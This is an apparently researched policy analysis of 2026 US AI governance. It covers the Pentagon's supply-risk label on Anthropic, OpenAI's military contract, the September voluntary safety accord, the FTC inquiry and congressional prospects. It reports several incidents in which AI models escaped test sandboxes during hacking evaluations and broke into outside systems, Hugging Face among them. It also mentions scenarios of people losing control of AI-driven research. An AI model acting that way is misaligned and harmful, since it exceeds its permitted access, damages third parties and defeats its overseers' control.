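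The D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon acted because of Anthropic's "refusal to assent to a contract term", not because of its support for AI regulation. Hegseth's threat on February 24 is strong evidence for this finding, since he tied the threat to the contract term and did not ask the company to stop campaigning for regulation. If Anthropic had signed, he would presumably have kept it as a supplier.

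Lin better explains why the response was so severe. It is normal to drop a supplier that refuses a contract term, but not to ban its products from the Treasury, which had no dispute over that term. The D.C. Circuit didn't have to explain the wider ban because it was reviewing only the designation under the 2018 law. Most likely, the refusal started the dispute, and Anthropic's public criticism and perceived politics made the punishment harsher.

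The judges' backgrounds partly match their votes. President Biden appointed Lin, according to Breaking Defense (2026), and Trump appointed both judges in the D.C. Circuit majority, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But the dissenter, Karen LeCraft Henderson, is also a Republican appointee. She thought Congress had aimed the 2018 law at deception, not at a supplier that openly enforces its terms. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between obeying and being called a security threat. CCIA, a trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, made a similar point in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). If they are right, the Pentagon could do the same to any company that refuses, whatever its standing with the administration.

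On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gave Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that it would grant the rehearing. Morse cited three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. Until the court decides, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems under the 2018 law.

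Anthropic's request that the military accept its two limits is graded *reversed* because the Pentagon had worked under those limits for about two years before demanding their removal.

### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon covered classified systems. In public, the company described limits that sounded much like Anthropic's: no mass surveillance of Americans and no use of its models to direct autonomous weapons. But OpenAI accepted the principle that the Pentagon could use its models for any lawful purpose. Its limits relied heavily on existing law and Pentagon policy, supplemented by technical safeguards that OpenAI would run itself.

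The difference would matter for a use that is legal but the developer considers unsafe. Pentagon policy does not rule out drones that choose their own targets. Suppose the Pentagon's lawyers and senior officials approve one. Anthropic's terms would have forbidden using Claude in it. A limit that follows law and policy would not forbid this kind of use, although OpenAI's technical safeguards might still prevent it.

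If the Pentagon had given OpenAI the same terms it refused Anthropic, that would be the clearest evidence that standing decides outcomes. An internal memo by Amodei, leaked in March, gives a reason to doubt that it did. He wrote that the Pentagon disfavoured Anthropic for not supporting Trump, for supporting AI regulation and for holding to its limits, but he also called the "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal "safety theater". If OpenAI's protections were empty, the Pentagon signed with a company that asked for less, rather than granting a friendlier company what it had refused Anthropic, and this weakens his claim that Anthropic's politics counted against it.

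Amodei was writing about a rival at a bitter moment, so his description of the deal should be treated with caution. But Hegseth's January order also supports the conclusion that officials would probably have refused the two limits from any company. The order covered every AI supplier and came seven weeks before the break with Anthropic.

### When officials listened to Anthropic

The events of April fit badly with the hypothesis that a company's standing affects how its proposals are received. While the government was fighting Anthropic in court, the company briefed senior officials at several agencies on its Mythos model. Amodei met White House officials on April 17, and around that time the NSA and NASA reportedly began using the model. Within two months, the president issued the June order on frontier models, which the Center for American Progress traces to Mythos. He therefore acted on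 a warning from a company his administration distrusted.

Officials could do this because they didn't have to take Anthropic's word for it. The Al Habtoor Research Centre reports that Senator Mark Warner told a Senate hearing that, according to the NSA's director, Mythos broke into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours in a government test. Vice President Vance warned technology executives, including Amodei, that such models could let attackers cripple small banks, hospitals and water plants. A company's reputation probably matters less when officials can check its claims. If so, it would matter more for dangers that are harder to demonstrate, such as a future model escaping human control.

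Officials also held back OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in June and restored Anthropic's models within three weeks. These actions count against the hypothesis too, but less strongly, because only Anthropic faced a legal order. The quick restoration may also have had little to do with goodwill, since even officials who disliked Anthropic had reasons to want its model back. According to the Al Habtoor Research Centre, the ban cut off the NSA's access to Mythos, and more than 100 cybersecurity executives protested that it hurt defenders.

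OpenAI had better relations with the administration but still did not get everything it wanted. In June 2026 it asked for Commerce's testing centre to lead evaluations and for the findings to be public, and it got neither.

### Hostility to the company or to the proposal?

The 2025 action plan allows a rough comparison between companies. Of the eight safety requests that only Anthropic made, the White House adopted one as asked and two in some other form, ignored four and did the opposite of one. OpenAI made two requests on its own, and the White House adopted one as asked and the other in weaker form. Google made one request alone, which failed. Anthropic wanted, among other things, a possible duty to test models and tighter limits on chip sales, which would have cost American companies money or restricted what they could do. Neither of OpenAI's requests would have done so. Anthropic's harder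 requests would explain its lower success rate without any favouritism, and eleven requests are too few to support a firm conclusion.

The Pentagon dispute more clearly separates the effect of Anthropic's standing from that of disagreement with its proposal. Officials had already decided to refuse such limits from every supplier, so disagreement is enough to explain why they refused the two Anthropic proposed. It isn't enough to explain the government-wide ban or the language about the company's politics. Anthropic's standing seems to have affected how the government treated the company more than how it responded to the proposal.

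The effect of Anthropic's standing can't be completely separated from the content of its proposals, because those proposals are much of the reason its standing is poor. Sacks distrusted the company because of its support for regulation, and Hegseth because of its limits on military use. A cleaner test would require a developer on good terms with the administration to refuse the same clause. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that his other suppliers had never raised its concerns, and they have less reason to do so now. Trade associations told Lin's court that their members feared similar treatment. If that fear stops companies from making proposals, a count of accepted and rejected proposals won't show the effect.

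## How did the administration answer calls to slow AI development?

In 2026 the heads of several frontier developers said that AI should advance more slowly, at least until safety work caught up. President Trump refused to hold the industry back. On September 29 he and six companies instead signed a voluntary agreement. The companies promised to monitor their models and bring in outside auditors, but they did not promise to slow development.

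### Who wanted a slower pace, and on what terms

Anthropic raised the idea of slowing AI development on June 4 in a post called "When AI builds itself". According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*, Anthropic reported that its models were doing a growing share of the company's research, and it described three possible futures. In the first, which Anthropic thought unlikely, progress levels off. In the second, AI keeps speeding up research while people supervise it. In the third, AI takes over the research completely, and people might lose control of the result.

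Anthropic wanted the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", but said developers everywhere would have to slow down together, or the "least cautious" would catch up. It did not offer to pause alone, and five days later it released Fable 5.

The condition makes sense from a single company's position. Suppose four developers would each like six more months of safety tests before training a stronger model. If only one waits, it loses customers, and a company that didn't wait ends up with the strongest model in the world. All four might wait if each could be sure the others would. But American companies can't bind their Chinese competitors, and competitors who agree to hold back products risk breaking antitrust law, so in practice Anthropic was asking for something that only governments could arrange.

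By September more executives wanted to slow AI development. *'We can't stifle it'* (Kinnard, 2026) reported that Anthropic's Dario Amodei had called that month on the leading companies to slow down. Elon Musk of xAI and Sam Altman of OpenAI also wanted to let safety measures catch up. Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg played down the danger of runaway AI and stressed that each company was responsible for the safety of its own products.

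These positions partly match the companies' interests. If everyone slowed down, Anthropic and OpenAI would keep their lead, Nvidia would probably sell fewer chips, and Meta would need longer to catch up. Musk's position matches his company's interests less well, because xAI was also behind.

Anthropic and OpenAI also had reasons to develop AI quickly. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion in a leaked share prospectus, while warning investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. It halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns on September 28, and the next day it announced products designed to make AI more independent, including a personal assistant.

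### The incidents of summer 2026

In 2026 several models got out of the closed environments where developers were testing their hacking skills, and reached real computers. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, counts four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models reached the internet during an evaluation and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI disclosed similar incidents. The best-known case was in July, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's servers.

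These incidents happened during testing, so a rule about public release would not have prevented them. The voluntary process in Trump's June order would not have either, because it concerns who gets a model shortly before release.

It is less clear that the break-ins justify a slowdown. A developer could isolate its tests better without slowing down. But on September 29 The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the break-ins. According to Duball's summary of emails seen by the newspaper, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, executives had called for faster testing, and the tests went ahead without adequate security checks. If that account is right, haste was part of the cause, and better isolation would be hard to guarantee without more time. However, the emails concern only one company.

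### Why Trump said no

On the day of the signing, Trump promised that he would "never stifle the growth" of AI and rejected calls for "guardrails". He mainly argued that AI is a race with China in which there is no second place, and that the technology would produce "unbelievable growth" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Vice President JD Vance also spoke that day in favour of working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

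Trump also said that America was "leading by a lot", which weakens his argument about China, because a country with a large lead risks less by delaying than one that is barely ahead.

He also told reporters that models are so complex that it is hard for an outsider to "get into" them. But government scientists were already testing models, and the agreement he signed that day relies on outside auditors. Another of his arguments was that the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would catch people who misused AI. That may work for criminals who use a model, but it is poorly suited to the summer's incidents, because criminal hacking laws generally require that somebody meant to break in, and nobody is known to have told OpenAI's models to attack Hugging Face. A class action filed against OpenAI in a California court may partly settle how the law applies to such incidents. The plaintiffs argue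 that the company can't defend itself by saying that its models acted on their own.

Trump's position on China also ruled out the condition Anthropic had set, because a worldwide slowdown would need China. The US and China had just agreed on a channel for AI incidents, but he didn't want to go much further, asking, "Why would I want to do anything?" The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) presented this as a refusal despite the progress at the summit with President Xi.

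The president has no general power to slow AI development in the United States. He could still have asked the companies to agree on a pace when he met with most of the leading executives on September 29. Anthropic's request for an option to slow or pause is graded *not taken up*.

### What the six companies signed

The agreement is titled the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, and Trump published it as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It has one page of text and one of signatures. Trump signed it with Amodei, Huang, Musk, Zuckerberg, Google's Sundar Pichai and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, came to the White House lunch, but their companies did not sign.

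webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces most of the text. Each company promised four "layers of controls and audits":

1. *Internal controls.* The company monitors what its models can do, and their alignment (whether they behave as intended), during training and deployment. The areas include cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The controls should also ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
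2. *An internal team.* Its staff check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. *An outside auditor or evaluator.* This independent body assesses whether the controls work as intended.
4. *A board committee.* Independent directors receive reports from the staff and the auditors, and make sure that the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards. They accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the four steps into laws or regulations, but set no date or criteria for doing so. The agreement contains no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution.

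The first step addresses a real gap by covering models during training, when a company may be the only one that knows they exist. But under the agreement, the outside auditor only has to check whether the controls are "operating as intended". If a company tests a model's hacking skills once a month during training, and the auditor confirms that it did so, the report could be favourable even if the model became dangerous two days after a test. A good auditor would object that monthly tests are too rare, but the agreement doesn't require the auditor to assess that.

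### The agreement beside earlier requests and promises

Most of the requests below come from the companies' June and July plans. The 2023 column refers to the commitments seven companies made to President Biden. The grades describe what the administration did, not what the companies may do on their own.

| Request | Who asked | July 2023 commitments | September 2026 agreement | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
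| Option to slow or pause, coordinated worldwide | Anthropic | Nothing | Nothing | Not taken up |
| Compulsory outside reviews | Anthropic, OpenAI | Independent experts do some of the testing before release | Outside auditor checks the company's controls; voluntary | Adopted in weaker form |
| Compulsory federal tests before release | OpenAI | Nothing | Nothing | Not taken up |
| Compulsory public safety reports | Anthropic, OpenAI | Companies publish their systems' capabilities and limits | Reports go to a board committee | Not taken up |
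| Compulsory reports of serious incidents | Anthropic, OpenAI | Companies share what they learn about managing risks with governments and one another | No duty to tell anyone outside the company | Not taken up |
| Industry-backed body sets standards and verifies voluntary audits under federal oversight | Google | Companies share good practice | Companies meet to set standards; no separate body | Adopted in weaker form |
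| Each company takes responsibility for its own products | Meta, Nvidia | Companies carry out their own promises | Signatories endorse the principle in the opening statement | Adopted as asked |

The signatories declared that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". This is closest to the position of Huang and Zuckerberg, the two executives who had played down the danger and had been saying almost the same thing. The similarity doesn't prove that either man wrote the sentence, since Trump had also long preferred self-regulation.

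The companies promised less openness in 2026 than in 2023. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), the earlier promises covered the results of red-team tests and research on bias and privacy. The four steps of 2026 omit these, along with the earlier promises on model weights, outside reports of flaws and the marking of AI-generated content. The new promises are stronger on management because they cover all of training and make named groups responsible for following up on problems.

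Only Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI made both sets of promises. The think tank CNAS (2023) considered the earlier commitments meaningful because the seven signatories included most of the companies able to build frontier models. The 2026 group includes the American developers with the strongest models, but not Microsoft or Amazon, which signed in 2023.

### Old practice or a first step?

Rugaber and colleagues point out that the companies were already doing some of what they promised, or had committed to it before. They promised regular meetings, for example, but OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic had already formed an industry body for frontier safety in July 2023, within a week of making their promises to Biden. The outside audits are newer, but Illinois will require them of large developers from 2028, so the agreement mainly brings them forward.

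Critics made similar complaints about both agreements. Tech Policy Press' *How Tech Companies Can Make Recent AI Commitments Count* called the 2023 promises "vague or incomplete" on accountability, enforcement and timelines, and the 2026 text had the same three gaps when the companies signed it. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that he was sceptical of putting so much faith in self-policing after the hacking incidents. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. Of the critics' views, his was the closest to that of the executives who wanted to slow down, since they also blamed the race.

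Desai (2026), whose firm sells audits, made the most specific criticism in *Schellman CEO*, objecting that the signatories hadn't defined who may act as an auditor, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. One company could hire a firm that helped design its controls and have it examine only a few of them, another could pay for a thorough review, and both would have kept their promise. Desai's firm would gain from stricter rules on who may do this work, but the text clearly leaves these terms undefined. Anthropic had anticipated this problem in its June framework, which proposed government ratings for evaluators.

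Several signatories defended the agreement as a beginning. Zuckerberg told reporters that it wasn't "the only thing we will ever do", and Amodei called it a start. They probably had different next steps in mind, because Amodei wants the federal government to be able to block models and Zuckerberg has urged it to speed up development. The White House adviser David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility", and Basu thought Sacks was treating the job as finished.

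Londoño (2026), in the Cato Institute commentary *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomed the agreement as a path towards self-regulation but thought it left questions unanswered. The best argument for this view is speed, since six companies can start hiring auditors within weeks, while Congress has debated frontier AI for years without passing a safety law. The argument holds only if the companies do hire auditors and outsiders can judge the quality of the audits.

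### What had happened by early December

At the signing, Trump said he would name someone to oversee the agreement and that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise". On October 4 he chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force". According to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), the other members include Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office; and the Pentagon's Emil Michael, who had led the negotiations with Anthropic over military use. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Its job is much wider than overseeing the agreement and includes keeping America ahead in AI. It isn't clear whether Trump regards the group as the promised committee.

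The companies met the task force on December 3 and accepted their first deadlines. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them from a White House statement:

| Deadline | What each company committed to |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical controls |
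| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

These dates only partly resolve the complaint about timelines. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could hire an auditor on December 31 and receive its first report in 2028 without missing a deadline. The board committee's meeting is only an aim. The auditors will also start before the minimum standards exist, so they can't assess much in their first month unless a company already has its own standards. Starting early could be useful if the companies let auditors comment on the draft standards, but an auditor who helps write them would later be checking its own work.

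The White House set a deadline for forming an internal team. If some of the six companies still had no such team two months after promising one, the agreement is changing what companies do. If they all had one already, the critics are right that it repeats existing practice. Both could be true of different companies, since Anthropic and OpenAI had safety teams long before they signed, while Nvidia is mainly a chipmaker.

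The companies also agreed to say by the end of the year how they would keep models out of computer systems they aren't supposed to enter, according to a Reuters report that The Jerusalem Post ran as *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. No signatory is known to have published an auditor's report or a board committee's findings, and the agreement doesn't require them to.

### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

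Trump left the FTC off his list of agencies that could deal with harmful AI, but the FTC was already investigating. In mid-October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The inquiry had begun in the summer, before the companies signed the agreement, and reportedly sought documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later in October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) reported that people at other AI companies had also received demands to testify.

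The FTC can act on this without an AI law. It has authority over deceptive practices, such as misleading customers about something that affects their choices. It also has authority over unfair practices, which cause substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh. If a developer advertised that it tested its models in a secure environment and knew that it didn't, the commission could treat the claim as deceptive. A break-in at another company is a harder case, because the victim may not be a consumer of the developer's product.

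This power could also give the September agreement some legal force. If a company publicly promises to hire an independent auditor and then doesn't, the FTC could argue that it misled customers who relied on the promise. Ferguson sits on the task force, so he would be well placed to notice a broken promise. But the FTC hasn't announced a policy of enforcing these promises, and its chairman belongs to an administration that prefers self-policing.

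Anthropic warned that the inquiry could bring significant costs and force changes in how it designs its models. The inquiry therefore gives the FTC more influence over developers than the agreement does, but it also gives them a reason to hide incidents. Investigators learn about incidents partly from company disclosures, so a developer that keeps quiet may avoid a subpoena. Anthropic and OpenAI had both proposed a legal duty to report incidents, which would apply equally to careful and secretive companies. A one-time demand for documents doesn't replace such a duty, so the grade for their proposal remains *not taken up*.

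### What a Democratic Congress could change

When the six companies signed, House Speaker Mike Johnson offered little hope that Congress would pass a law. According to Duball, he said that technical progress had made an earlier House report on AI obsolete and called consensus "elusive". Five weeks later, his party lost the House and the Senate.

The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda and expects hearings and subpoenas. Investigations are the quickest way for Democrats to affect the companies, because a committee can question executives and demand documents without the president's consent. A committee could ask for the auditors' reports that the September agreement leaves private.

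Legislation will be harder. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that strong AI laws had become much more likely but would still need Trump's signature. Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of both houses. The September agreement may be the easiest place to start, since Trump has put his name to the idea that its steps could become law. Democrats might also revive the Obernolte–Trahan draft's proposal for licensed auditors without its preemption of state laws. The auditors would fill much of the gap Desai described.

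A legal slowdown is much less likely. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September to ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) reported that Casar wants the next Congress to prioritize a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. Anthropic described a similar danger in June. But an American ban would not bind developers in China, so it would not meet Anthropic's condition that everyone slow down together. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Team Human, a campaign outside Congress, is demanding an international agreement instead. That would require a president willing to negotiate one.
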